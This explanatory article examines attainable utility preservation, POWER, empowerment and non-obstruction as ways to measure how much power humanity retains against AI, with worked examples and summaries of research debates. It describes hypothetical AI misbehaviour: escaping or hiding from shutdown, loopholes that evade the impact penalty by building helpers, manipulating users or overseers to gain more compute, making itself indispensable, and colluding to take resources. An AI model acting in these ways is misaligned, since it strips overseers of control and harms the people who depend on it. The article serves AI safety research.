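# Attainable utility preservation as a measure of humanity's retained power

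## What attainable utility is and how the original penalty works

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for limiting the side effects of an artificial intelligence (AI) agent. The agent works on its task and receives a penalty for each action that changes how well it could pursue other goals. Alexander Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, published the method with two colleagues in 2019 and tested it on simulated agents that push crates and vases around small grids. The idea is also relevant to people, because one prominent philosophical account defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and much of the worry about advanced AI is that people will lose this ability. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), sketches two futures in which humanity has lost control. In one, highly intelligent agents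 collude and take resources from people; in the other, thousands of narrow systems compete for human attention and nobody can easily uproot them. These scenarios raise the question of whether a penalty built for one agent in a small world could also measure how much power humanity keeps over its future.

### States, actions and values

AUP belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from experience which behaviour earns the most reward. Researchers usually describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, including, for example, the positions of a robot and some crates and whether a vase is whole. A reward function R represents a goal by assigning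 a number to what happens. For example, the goal "reach the door" becomes a reward of 1 for arriving at the door and 0 for everything else. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much less later rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so a reward of 1 at every step, for ever, adds up to 1/(1 − γ). That is 10 if γ is 0.9, and 250 if γ is 0.996, the default in the 2019 experiments. An agent with a γ of 0.9 cares about little beyond its immediate surroundings, while an agent with a γ of 0.996 looks hundreds of steps ahead.

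The value V of a state, for a given goal, is the total discounted reward the agent would expect from that state onwards if it followed the best possible policy for that goal. The value Q of an action in a state is the total it would expect if it took that action first and then followed the best policy. V is therefore the largest Q available in the state, and Q equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state. An agent can use this relation to learn Q. After each step, it shifts its stored estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action it can now take.

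These values are also called "attainable utilities" (AUs), a name that emphasizes what the agent could achieve for a goal *if* it pursued that goal. A robot whose job is painting has an AU for washing floors even if it never washes one, and that AU drops if someone takes away the mop. *Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), a series of posts Turner wrote under a pen name, calls the AUs of all kinds of goals taken together the "attainable utility landscape", which differs from one actor to the next. A flood that covers a forest lowers the deer's AU for survival and raises that of the fish. On this view, an event matters to an actor through its effect on what the actor can do, and details of the world that affect nobody's abilities are left out.

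### The AUP reward

Turner and his colleagues posted the original paper, *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, in February 2019 and last revised it in June 2020. The paper starts from the problem that designers often specify the wrong reward function. They can correct the function once they see the agent misbehave, but by then the agent may have done damage that the correction can't undo, as when a factory robot wrecks an expensive machine. The designers want an agent that can still do well on the right goal once they specify it, but nobody can tell the agent in advance what that goal is.

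*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gets round this with a set of auxiliary goals, which serve only to test whether the agent's abilities have changed. The right goal need not be among them, and in the experiments the auxiliary reward functions were random. The method assumes that a change in the agent's ability to pursue one goal usually affects its ability to pursue others. A broken machine hinders every goal that involves its products, and a dead battery hinders nearly everything, so an agent that keeps its ability to pursue a handful of arbitrary goals will probably keep its ability to pursue the right one.

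The agent also needs something to compare its actions with. For this it has a "no-op", written ∅, the action of doing nothing. In state s, the agent scores a possible action a as follows:

AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the task, and Qᵢ is the agent's AU for the i-th auxiliary goal. The penalty is the absolute difference between the agent's AU after the action and its AU after doing nothing, summed over all auxiliary goals. This sum is the distance the action moves the agent across its AU landscape. The scale term is the agent's total AU after doing nothing, though designers may instead use the penalty of some mild action. The coefficient λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task.

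Suppose a factory robot has three auxiliary goals: keeping the floor clean, making widgets and stacking crates. If it does nothing, its AUs for them are 10, 8 and 6, so the scale term is 24. The table compares doing nothing with three possible actions.

| | Do nothing | Damage the widget machine | Improve the widget machine | Strip the widget machine to build a floor cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
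| AU, clean floor | 10 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| AU, widgets | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| AU, crates | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total AU | 24 | 20 | 28 | 24 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Scaled penalty | 0 | 4/24 | 4/24 | 8/24 |

Damaging the machine lowers one AU from 8 to 4, which gives a penalty of 4/24, or about 0.17. With the paper's default λ of 0.67, this reduces the robot's reward by about 0.11. If the shortest route to a task reward of 1 runs over the machine, that route is worth about 0.89. At a discount factor of 0.996, a detour is better if it incurs no penalty and adds no more than 29 steps. With a smaller λ, the robot would accept fewer extra steps to avoid the machine.

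The improvement, which raises the same AU from 8 to 12, receives the same penalty as the damage. The designers would hardly mind a robot that became better at the right goal, but penalizing gains also discourages the robot from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the robot predicts that its designers will switch it off if it does nothing. Once off, it can't achieve any goal, so an action that keeps it running, such as hiding in the factory, raises nearly all its AUs compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage that action. Using the absolute value of the change penalizes it, along with many other ways of gaining power.

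The last column also shows that gains do not cancel losses, because the penalty uses the absolute value of each change. The robot's total AU is 24 before and after, but the penalty is twice as large as for simple damage because two abilities have changed.

Dividing by the scale term corrects for a change of units common to all the goals, but it doesn't determine how much each goal counts relative to the others. Multiplying a reward function by ten leaves its best policy unchanged but multiplies its AU by ten. If the designers do this to all three goals, the penalty for damaging the machine becomes 40/240, the same value as before. If they do it to the widget goal alone, the penalty becomes 40/96, or about 0.42. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), which applied the method to larger simulated worlds, uses a simpler formula that averages the absolute changes over the auxiliary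 goals and has no separate scale term. The penalty for damaging the machine is then 4/3 before multiplication by λ, and the designers must choose λ to suit the size of the AUs.

### POWER and empowerment

AUP concerns changes in ability. The literature has two main measures of how much ability an actor has in a given state, and only one of them is defined in terms of goals.

The first is POWER, in capitals, which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define as an actor's average attainable utility over a distribution of goals, with two adjustments:

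POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in the present state, which the actor cannot control. The factor in front turns a total over all future steps into something like an average per step, so the quantity does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

The second is empowerment, which comes from information theory and predates the AUP work by more than a decade. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivate it with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle in sight, because they like to be prepared. Formally, empowerment is the capacity, in bits, of the channel from an actor's actions to what its sensors register some number of steps later. This is the most information that the actions could carry about those readings, across all the ways the actor could choose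 its actions. In a world without chance, it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the actor can reach. Its appeal is that it doesn't refer to any goal, so Salge and his co-authors can use one formalism for money in a bank account, social rank among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium.

Suppose a person is in a room with a locked door and a corridor outside. The room and the corridor are two states, and each goal assigns each state a reward drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Without a key, the person stays in the room and collects its reward, which averages 1/2. With a key, the person can settle in whichever state has the higher reward, and the higher of the two averages 2/3. The key therefore raises POWER from 1/2 to 2/3. If it instead opened nine other rooms, each one step away and each fit to stay in, POWER would be 10/11. In the two-state case, the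 key raises one-step empowerment from 0 bits, since the person can reach only one state without it, to 1 bit.

Both measures are higher when the prisoner has the key, but they start from different values. Without the key, empowerment is 0, which means the prisoner has no perceptible influence on the world. POWER is 1/2, because sitting in a locked room satisfies some goals. A POWER value is therefore little guide to how much control someone has unless it is compared with the value in another situation.

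The two measures no longer agree once the locked room contains something the person can manipulate. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example that adapts easily to the room. The person has no key, but there are seven lamps on the wall, and at each of three steps the person can flip one switch or none. Eight choices at each step give 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits of empowerment, yet the person's four possible goals are all places outside that they can't reach. If the person instead has a key and the lamps are disconnected, they can leave for one of the four places at any of the three steps, or stay put. That gives 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits, so empowerment falls by more than half even though every goal is now within reach.

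The lamp example is constructed, and the measures do tend to rise and fall together in less contrived environments. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ranked the states of 1,000 randomly generated environments both by empowerment and by a score that rises with goal attainment, and found an average rank correlation of 0.58. Still, the example is a strong reason not to use empowerment to measure what humanity retains, since people could have a great many choices left and none that they care about. Turner and his colleagues also object in the AUP paper that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions. In the POWER paper they add that it requires an arbitrary number of steps, and they give an example in which the answer alternates forever depending on whether that number is odd or even.

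POWER leaves out the lamps only because someone chose a distribution of goals that excludes lamp patterns. If the distribution had included them, the prisoner would have scored well. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and point out that a distribution concentrated on a dead end gives that dead end the highest POWER.

POWER, in its basic form, also doesn't account for what the actor knows. If the prisoner's door had a combination lock instead of a key, the best possible policy would enter the right digits at once, so V would treat the room as unlocked even if the prisoner had no idea of the combination. The POWER paper makes the same point with a lottery. Some policy has the reader pick the winning ticket, but nobody would say that the reader has the power to win. In an appendix, the paper replaces the best possible policy with the best one the actor knows about. This change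 matters much more for people than for simulated agents, because people know very little of what would be best for them to do.

### Two changes on the way to humanity

Applying these tools to humanity means changing the AUP penalty in two respects.

Every Q in the formula belongs to the robot, so the penalty measures changes in the robot's abilities rather than people's. On the podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, told Turner that this seems backwards, because when a robot breaks a vase, the owner is bothered by no longer having a vase. Turner replied that a big part of the reason was ease of specification. A robot's designers know which actions it can take, whereas he did not know how to deal with the problems of quantifying a human's. He also thought that a robot which people can still correct gives them some protection. In the 2019 experiments, the agent learned its auxiliary Q-values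 over 6,000 practice episodes of at most 20 steps each. Nobody can rerun human society that way to find out what people could have achieved, so a measure of human AU has to rest on a model of what people can do, what they know and how well they would choose.

The other difference is what the number is for. AUP is a penalty used in training and planning to make the agent prefer milder actions to harsher ones, and designers can adjust λ until the behaviour looks right. A measure of humanity's power would be used to judge outcomes, including outcomes that no single agent chose, and for that purpose the absolute value is a serious defect. In the table, damage and improvement have the same penalty. That is tolerable for restraining a robot, but it would make the number useless as a report on people's abilities, because losing half of what they can do would score the same as gaining half as much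 again.

If we keep the sign of each change instead of taking its absolute value, the damage counts as −4/24 and the improvement as +4/24. The last action, which AUP penalizes by 8/24, counts as zero because the gain in floor-cleaning offsets the loss in widgets. We then have to decide whether more of one ability makes up for less of another and, when the abilities belong to different people, whether one person's gain makes up for another's loss.

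## Tracking the AI's own power as a stand-in for humanity's

We could avoid weighing one person's gain against another's loss if we could infer enough about people's abilities from the AI's own. The AI's abilities are also much easier to estimate. Turner has argued that they are a good enough measure for preventing the worst outcomes. In his view, an AI with a goal we would not endorse becomes dangerous by gaining power, so an AI that gains none will leave people able to get what they want. If he is right, we could track humanity's power indirectly by watching whether AI systems gain power.

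### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner's central claim in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020) is that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." He defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want. An asteroid strike is an "objective" catastrophe because it does this to people, AIs and animals, almost whatever their goals. He calls a goal aligned if its best policies do what we want, even for an agent that cares a great deal about the distant future.

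The conjecture combines two claims. Turner first claims that people's long-term AU stays reasonably high as long as they control the future. People who still have energy, resources, time and competence can recover from most misfortunes, even though human values may be fragile, in that a future built on a description of them that omitted boredom could be worthless. He also claims that an AI realistically has a reason to take control from people only if it wants power for its own goal. Most goals need resources, and an agent can achieve more if nobody else is using them. Even two agents with identical rewards for having power would compete, because each would have more power without the other.

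The claim about AI draws on theorems in the POWER paper, which, as Turner notes, apply only to optimal policies in worlds the agent can fully observe. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to theorems of this kind and argues that they apply to those of Turner and his co-authors. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, point out that most published examples of reward hacking, in which an AI scores well on a misspecified objective with undesirable results, are benign. This is compatible with the conjecture, which concerns optimal policies in the real world or something equally complex, but it leaves the conjecture with little direct evidence.

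Turner allows for exceptions. An agent rewarded for harming people would cause a catastrophe for its own sake, and an AI that mismanaged a power grid could set off a nuclear war without wanting power. The words "tend to" cover such cases, but they also weaken the step from the conjecture to a safeguard. Joe Collman, commenting on Turner's post, compared the conjecture with the claim that people teleported to the moon tend to die because of lack of oxygen, which is true but doesn't imply that people with oxygen would survive there. The safeguard needs a stronger premise, which Collman proposed as the official wording: leaving evil goals aside, if the optimal policy for a goal is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason.

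At the end of *Reframing Impact* in 2020, Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true. He gave the general idea of AUP an 85% chance of preventing catastrophe if the conjecture holds. By the general idea he meant an agent that does its task without gaining power in the ordinary sense, rather than any particular formula. Together these estimates imply a chance of about 60% that the conjecture is true and the idea works. He gave only a 25% chance that a simple closed-form solution to avoiding catastrophe exists.

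### The 2020 redesign

In the same series, Turner attempts such a formula for an agent that can instantly compute the best policy for any goal. He starts from the original penalty with a single auxiliary goal, survival. The reward is 1 at every step while the agent is on and 0 otherwise, so the agent's AU for survival is its expected discounted running time. This looks like a good proxy for power, because an agent that gathers resources, evades shutdown or takes over the world can expect to keep running longer.

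However, comparing an action with one step of inaction can miss an escape from shutdown. If the designers plan to switch the agent off in five minutes, the agent can do nothing for one step and still escape afterwards, so its AU is about the same whether or not it starts escaping now. Turner therefore considers comparing the agent's AU after it acts and then waits a week with its AU after it only waits a week. An agent that only waited would be off by then, so escaping would appear as a large gain in AU.

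This version still has a loophole, because the penalty concerns survival while the agent has a different goal. The agent could build a machine that monitors its behaviour and, whenever the agent tries to maximize its survival, limits it to its original expected running time. Its AU for survival would not change, and it could gain any amount of power for its real goal without a penalty.

Turner's remedy is to use the agent's own reward R as the auxiliary goal. The agent would seek power to do better at R, but it can't become better at R while its AU for R stays the same. The AUP reward is R minus a penalty, so the agent can never expect more AUP reward than it could obtain of R. Limiting its AU for R therefore also limits the AUP reward it can get.

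A small example illustrates the three further changes that follow. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each widget and can make one widget per step, which gives it an AU of 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. A seller offers it a second machine that would raise its output by half, and the offer expires after this step. The robot also has some rare steel that it can turn into five widgets now but that would otherwise be useful later. The table ignores one step of discounting and gives each penalty as a multiple of λ.

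| | Do nothing | Make one widget | Use up the rare steel | Get the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward now | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| AU in the next state | 100 | 100 | 96 | 150 |
| Q, the sum of the two | 100 | 101 | 101 | 150 |
| Penalty with R as the auxiliary goal | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Penalty ignoring the reward now | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Penalty with the new scale | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 1 |
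| Penalty for increases only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If R is the auxiliary goal and nothing else changes, the robot is penalized for every widget, because Q includes the immediate reward. Turner only wants to discourage gains in power, so he ignores the immediate reward and compares the AUs in the next state. The robot can then take any reward available now without penalty, as long as doing so doesn't leave it better able to earn reward later. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if it is safe for the agent to take as much reward as it can in a single step.

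The new scale is meant for agents that are already very capable. The original penalty divides by the AU after inaction, which is large for such an agent, so even a dangerous gain can receive a small penalty. Turner thought an agent might raise its AU from 0.5 to 0.9 of the maximum by being more useful to its designers, but that going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power from people. He therefore divides by the disadvantage of inaction, V(s) − Q(s, ∅), which is the AU the agent loses by doing nothing for one step instead of acting optimally. If the machine in the example stayed on sale, the robot could idle now and get it at the next step, so idling would lower its AU by only about 1.5. The old scale would give a penalty of about 0.01λ for getting the machine at once. The disadvantage of inaction is also about 1.5, so the new scale keeps the penalty at about λ.

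Finally, Turner stops penalizing decreases. In the original method a decrease in some arbitrary ability could be a sign of damage, but an agent already has a reason not to lose ability at its own task. Cautious behaviour also often lowers its AU, since it means passing up chances to do better, and the designers don't want to discourage that. If F(s, a) is the agent's expected AU for R in the state that follows action a, the final formula is:

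AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × max(F(s, a) − F(s, ∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

The denominator is zero when no action is better than inaction, and the agent then does nothing. Turner tested the formula in one small simulated world with an off-switch and said that problems remained.

### Objections to the formula

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised the hardest of these problems to fix, part of which a commenter named Ofer had pointed out earlier. AU depends on what the agent itself can do from now on, and a capable agent can restrict its own future actions. Suppose it builds a helper that pursues the same goal and can also restrict the agent's actions. Once the helper is working, the goal advances equally well whether the agent acts or does nothing, so the difference in the formula stays at zero.

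Turner had expected the use of R to prevent this, because building a powerful helper should count as a gain. Armstrong replied that the agent could arrange the helper's restrictions so that it would lose nothing by pausing during construction either, and the penalty would stay at zero throughout. Turner basically agreed, and wondered whether some other design would remove the agent's incentive to do this. The problem had survived all his changes, which he took as some evidence, though not strong, that it was harder than earlier ones. The difficulty applies to measuring power in general, because an actor can have enormous influence through others while its own options look unchanged.

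Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, objected that a penalty on the agent's own reward cannot capture side effects even in principle. Random auxiliary goals have a fair chance of covering outcomes that people care about, whereas the agent's reward is by assumption the wrong goal. She imagined an AI designing new viruses in a laboratory. If the AI accidentally let one escape, most people could die without the AI getting any better at its task, so it would receive no penalty. But it would be penalized for reading biology textbooks, because that would make it better at its task.

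Turner replied that he was trying to prevent a superintelligent AI from taking over, and that his formula was wildly inappropriate for other problems. He suggested that a clever enough system would avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over it, because it would realize that breaking them would get it in trouble. That may be a fair answer about vases, but it doesn't help with accidents, which the AI never chose. He also agreed with Krakovna that what ultimately matters is the impact on people, meaning the change in their AU, and that an agent that only preserves its own ability to do what people want has not done enough. They disagreed about whether the AI's lack of power reliably shows that people have kept theirs.

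Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the POWER paper, doubted that the AI's own power was being measured, at least with this formula. He considered the version with auxiliary goals quite a good proxy for power, except in very strange circumstances or when an agent is trying to get around it. When R is the only goal left, he thought, the agent is told to optimize R but not long-term R, which has little to do with power. Turner compared this to a factory manager who must make a lot of paperclips but will lose his job if he increases production capacity. Shah asked whether that would forbid repairing a broken machine, making the staff work longer hours, or using propaganda to get people to hand over their paperclips. Turner called these good questions and left them open.

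The widget robot has a version of the same problem. Suppose it has no wire and can earn nothing this step, so the best it can do is fetch some. The disadvantage of inaction is then the discounted difference between its AU after fetching wire and its AU after idling. The fraction in the formula comes to 1/γ, and the penalty is about λ, the same as for getting the second machine. If a trip for wire yields ten widgets, the robot will go only if λ is below about 10. But at that setting it will also get the second machine, which brings it about 50 extra widgets for a single penalty. In this example, at least, no value of λ gives a robot that works normally and doesn't get the second machine, which fits Krakovna's suspicion that the agent would either do nothing or just optimize its reward.

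Another problem is that reward shapes an AI during training, but the AI may end up pursuing something other than R. Turner has since added a note to these posts warning that it is a misconception to think a reward function specifies an AI's goal. If the AI does pursue something else, its AU for R does not measure its ability to get what it wants, and the main reason for choosing R as the auxiliary goal disappears.

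### From one AI to a civilization

Even if someone solves these problems and can reliably measure how much power an AI has gained, the measurement will cover only that AI. Turner says that his conjecture leaves out "structural risk", the broader consequences when others deploy similar agents too. Those consequences may be most of what matters for humanity as a whole.

If a rule barred each AI from gaining control of more than a thousandth of the economy, a thousand AIs could still take over all of it without breaking the rule. Regulators could add up the gains, but the sum of the AIs' separate abilities can understate their combined power, because AIs acting together may be able to shut down a port or a power grid that none of them could shut down alone. Competition would also make such limits hard to keep. On AXRP, Turner imagined that every developer had a knob for how much impact its AI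 may have. With many developers deciding independently, each under pressure to turn the knob up a little more, he expected someone to turn it too far.

One AI could in theory police all the others, but it would need a great deal of power, which AUP is meant to stop it from gaining. Turner accepted this consequence, writing that AUP holds back well-meaning agents as much as dangerous ones, so it makes little sense to speak of a "low-impact singleton" (a singleton is a single agent that controls the future). If every AI gains little power, people have to keep the whole system in order themselves, and the AIs' own AUs contain no information about whether people can.

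People can also lose power to other people. If a government installs a face-recognition system that works equally well for twenty years, citizens lose the ability to organize without the government knowing. Officials gain power over them, and the AI gains none. Dependence can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. If a country's doctors rely on a diagnostic AI for a generation and stop learning to diagnose, they can no longer do without it, even if it never improves. Over that generation the AI does gain power, since it could now demand a lot in return for continuing to work, and a broad enough set of auxiliary goals would include making such demands. But AUP compares each action with inaction at that moment, and a single routine diagnosis barely changes the AI's bargaining position.

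Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered something like this the default way for things to go badly. In this scenario, AI makes the world change faster and become more complex, and people understand less and less until they must rely on AI to accomplish anything. He asked in what sense such a future involves more impact than the one the designers intended. Turner listed the same worry among his reasons for pessimism about impact measures, and said he was not that excited about using them to restrain advanced AI.

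An AI's gain in power can also be good for people. A medical AI that acquires laboratories and knowledge becomes better able to achieve many goals, and if it cures diseases, its patients do too. If we counted every gain by an AI as a loss to humanity, we would count the cure as a setback. When a commenter on Turner's post suggested that even a friendly AI would take control away from people, Turner answered that a powerful agent that helps you get what you want doesn't destroy your ability to get it, so it isn't a catastrophe.

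His answer depends on the AI continuing to help, and we can't tell from the AI's own AUs whether it will. Suppose two AIs have identical factories, laboratories and knowledge, but one carries out people's requests and the other ignores them. Both have the same AU for every goal, whichever goals they actually pursue. Yet people can achieve far more living alongside the helpful AI. To measure that difference, we have to estimate what the people themselves could achieve, given how the AI would respond to them.

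## Tracking what people themselves can achieve

The alternative is to estimate a person's abilities directly, with and without the AI running. Turner proposed such a comparison in 2020 and called it "non-obstruction". An AI is non-obstructive if switching it on doesn't make a person less able to achieve any goal in a given set.

### Non-obstruction

Turner imagines a game between a person and an AI, in which the person first decides whether to switch the AI on. A goal P is a payoff function, which assigns a number to every way the game can end. For each goal the person has a policy, pol(P), which is what they would do if P were their goal. The AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if

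V(on, P) ≥ V(off, P) for every goal P in the set.

V(on, P) and V(off, P) are both attainable utilities of the person. V(on, P) is the payoff the person can expect for P if they switch the AI on and follow pol(P) while the AI follows its own policy. V(off, P) is the payoff they can expect without the AI. Turner calls their difference the AI's impact on P. Unlike the AUP penalty, this difference can be positive or negative.

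In his simplest example, a person who leaves the AI off can choose between donuts and dogs. If they switch it on, the AI makes the choice, and it can also choose pancakes, which the person can't get alone. The table covers six goals, one for each possible ranking of the three options, with a payoff of 10 for the favourite, 5 for the second choice and 0 for the last.

| Order of preference | AI off | On, always pancakes | On, always donuts | On, always dogs | On, asks first |
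|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancakes, donuts, dogs | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Pancakes, dogs, donuts | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Donuts, pancakes, dogs | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Donuts, dogs, pancakes | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Dogs, pancakes, donuts | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Dogs, donuts, pancakes | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

An AI that always makes pancakes obstructs the four goals that don't put pancakes first. One that always picks donuts obstructs three goals and helps with none, as does one that always picks dogs. Any fixed choice obstructs somebody, because once the AI is on, the outcome no longer depends on what the person wants. A fixed choice is good only if the designers guessed the person's goal correctly.

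The last column adapts a construction of Turner's in which the person tells the AI their goal at every turn and the AI does its best to achieve it. This AI also has just one policy, but the policy responds to what the person does, which depends on their goal. An AI that gave the choice between donuts and dogs back to the person would also pass the test, although it would be useless.

Turner wanted to explain why people want AI to be corrigible, by which he means that it lets people correct it and doesn't manipulate them. A corrigible AI can still be obstructive. For example, it might hurt one random person each day and otherwise do nothing, but never resist being switched off. An AI can also be non-obstructive when nobody can correct it, if it gives people great resources and then leaves them to decide their own future. Turner considers corrigibility mostly a means to non-obstruction, and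 a sensible one, because designers can hardly know in advance that an AI will leave so many of people's abilities intact.

With more than six goals, a graph is easier to read than a table. Turner puts goals along the horizontal axis and the person's AU on the vertical axis, then draws one line for the AI being "off" and another for it being "on". The "off" line is almost flat, with a slight rise at the things people actually value. Switching on a paperclip maximizer, an AI that tries to turn everything into paperclips, greatly raises AU for the goal of having many paperclips and lowers it nearly to zero for every other goal. Turner also describes a specialized helper that is good at painting things blue, helps its owner gather resources for most other purposes, and refuses to assist with torture. Its "on" line peaks at blue paint, drops below the "off" line at torture, and runs slightly above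 it elsewhere, so the helper is non-obstructive for any set of goals that excludes torture. For an AI that empowers people generally, the "on" line is higher across the whole range. A dictator AI that faithfully pursued the values people held on the day of its launch would obstruct most goals, including ones they might come to hold later.

Strict non-obstruction forbids an AI from reducing what a person can attain for any goal, even slightly. One critic imagined a person who can't yet tell which of two goals, P and Q, is theirs. Their present plan is excellent for Q but only 40% as good for P as it could be. An AI knows a plan that is 99% as good for Q and much better for P. Telling the person would lower what they can attain for Q by 1%, so the rule forbids the advice, although almost anyone unsure of their goal would want it. Turner and the critic agreed that a small margin would deal with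 the likely cases, for example by requiring the AI to preserve only 98% of each AU.

### The human behaviour model

The whole definition depends on pol, the function that maps each goal to what the person would do given that goal. It models human behaviour, including the person's mistakes, whereas V in AUP assumes the best possible policy.

With such a model, manipulation counts as a loss. Turner's example is a person who asks an AI which shoes to buy and ends up with blue ones, whatever colour they wanted at the start. Suppose they would get the colour they wanted nine times out of ten without the AI. With a payoff of 1 for the right colour, the AI raises their AU for blue shoes from 0.9 to 1 and lowers it for red and black shoes from 0.9 to 0. If V were calculated for the best possible policy, the AI's advice would make no difference, because the shop still stocks all three colours and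 the best policy for getting red shoes is to ignore the advice and buy them.

How much power a person loses to an AI also depends on the person, because the same AI obstructs a more capable person less. Turner remarks that if people were vastly superintelligent themselves, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer might leave most of their AUs unchanged, because they could protect whatever they cared about.

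Because of this dependence, an AI can do great harm without any drop in the measured AUs if the model overestimates people's skill. Suppose an AI replaces a town's hospital with a set of surgical instruments and a medical library. In a model where people learn surgery in a week, the townspeople have lost very little. The critic with the two plans made the general point that if V is computed as though people are good at pursuing their goals, the test guarantees nothing to people who are less capable than that.

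Underestimating people causes the opposite error. If the person in the pancake game picked at random between donuts and dogs, the AI that always makes pancakes would obstruct two of the six goals instead of four. An evaluator that underestimates how well people can run their own affairs would also underestimate what they lose when an AI takes over, and so would approve of a good deal of paternalism.

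Turner didn't think anyone could work out this function. He offered non-obstruction as a way of thinking about what people want from AI, and said that it was not a procedure for choosing an AI's policy. A measurement, however, requires the function or at least an approximation of it.

### Non-obstruction and the off-switch

Some things about non-obstruction can be proved without a detailed model of the person. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) studies a setting in which the person can control the AI only by asking it to shut down. The AI acts, the person decides whether to make the request, the AI acts again, and then it either shuts down or carries on.

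The two properties that matter most here are the AI's obedience and the person's vigilance. An AI is obedient if a shutdown request is certain to shut it down, even in situations where this person would never make one. A person is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever they would expect, given the information they have, to be better off with the AI shut down. The AI can affect vigilance by deceiving the person or withholding information, so Carey and Everitt ask whether its behaviour ensures that the person is always vigilant.

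They then imagine changing what the person wants and, as a result, how the person behaves. They call an AI non-obstructive for a given set of such changes if, after each one, the person can expect to do at least as well as if the AI had shut down. Their main theorem concerns all changes that don't themselves make the person less vigilant. An AI is non-obstructive for these changes if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

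One half of the proof shows that a vigilant person with an obedient AI never expects to do worse than under shutdown, because the person requests shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse, and the AI stops. For the other half, suppose the AI would disobey in some particular circumstance. Carey and Everitt construct a person who requests shutdown in exactly that circumstance, and whom disobedience harms so much that they do worse than they would have done under shutdown. The AI therefore obstructs this person. A similar construction works for a lapse in vigilance. The theorem partly confirms Michael Dennis's conjecture that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive.

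An AI that does what the person would want can still fail the test. The paper's running example is a chatbot that has learned to keep people talking. One of its possible policies is to manipulate the user into giving the wrong instruction, work out what the user really values, and then do the opposite of what they asked. Under this policy, the chatbot shuts down whenever it should. But if the user's values changed so that they only wanted the chatbot to obey, the same policy would give them a utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutdown.

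An AI can make itself indispensable even if it is obedient and the person is vigilant. Suppose a town's water supply starts at a neutral value of 0. An AI takes over the supply and lets the old pumps rust. The service is now worse, at −5, but shutting the AI down would leave the town without water, at −20. A vigilant town doesn't ask for shutdown, and the AI counts as non-obstructive because −5 is better than −20. To rule this out, Carey and Everitt add a third condition, caution, which requires that shutting the AI down would not leave the person below the neutral level. The AI in the example fails this condition, and would also fail Turner's original test, which compares an active AI with one the person never switched on.

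Obedience, vigilance and caution together guarantee that the person can expect a result no worse than neutral, but they don't protect every ability. Carey and Everitt point out that an AI could cure cancer while manipulating its overseer into giving it more computing power. A vigilant overseer would let the AI continue because the overall result is still good. Vigilance also has to hold with probability one, which requires constant supervision. Few people could supervise one complex AI that closely, let alone thousands.

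*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates these conditions in a more general off-switch game and argues that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. An AI may respond to every intervention and still produce bad outcomes, or produce good outcomes while ignoring people altogether. A working off-switch is therefore valuable, but it can't replace an estimate of what people can achieve.

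### Goal-attainment capability

The most developed attempt at such an estimate comes from Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher. In August 2025 they proposed a measure of human power that an AI could use as its objective, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025). A year later they derived a revised version from explicit axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026). They build this version in stages, from one person's ability to reach one goal to the long-term power of a whole population. Only the first stage, goal-attainment capability (C), concerns a single goal.

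A goal here is a set of states of the world in which the person has what they want, such as all the states in which they are at the seaside. C is the discounted probability that a person with this goal reaches one of those states, given how people actually behave:

- C(s) = 1 if the person has attained the goal in state s.
- C(s) = 0 if the world ends in s and the person hasn't attained it.
- C(s) = γ × the expected value of C in the next state, in all other cases.

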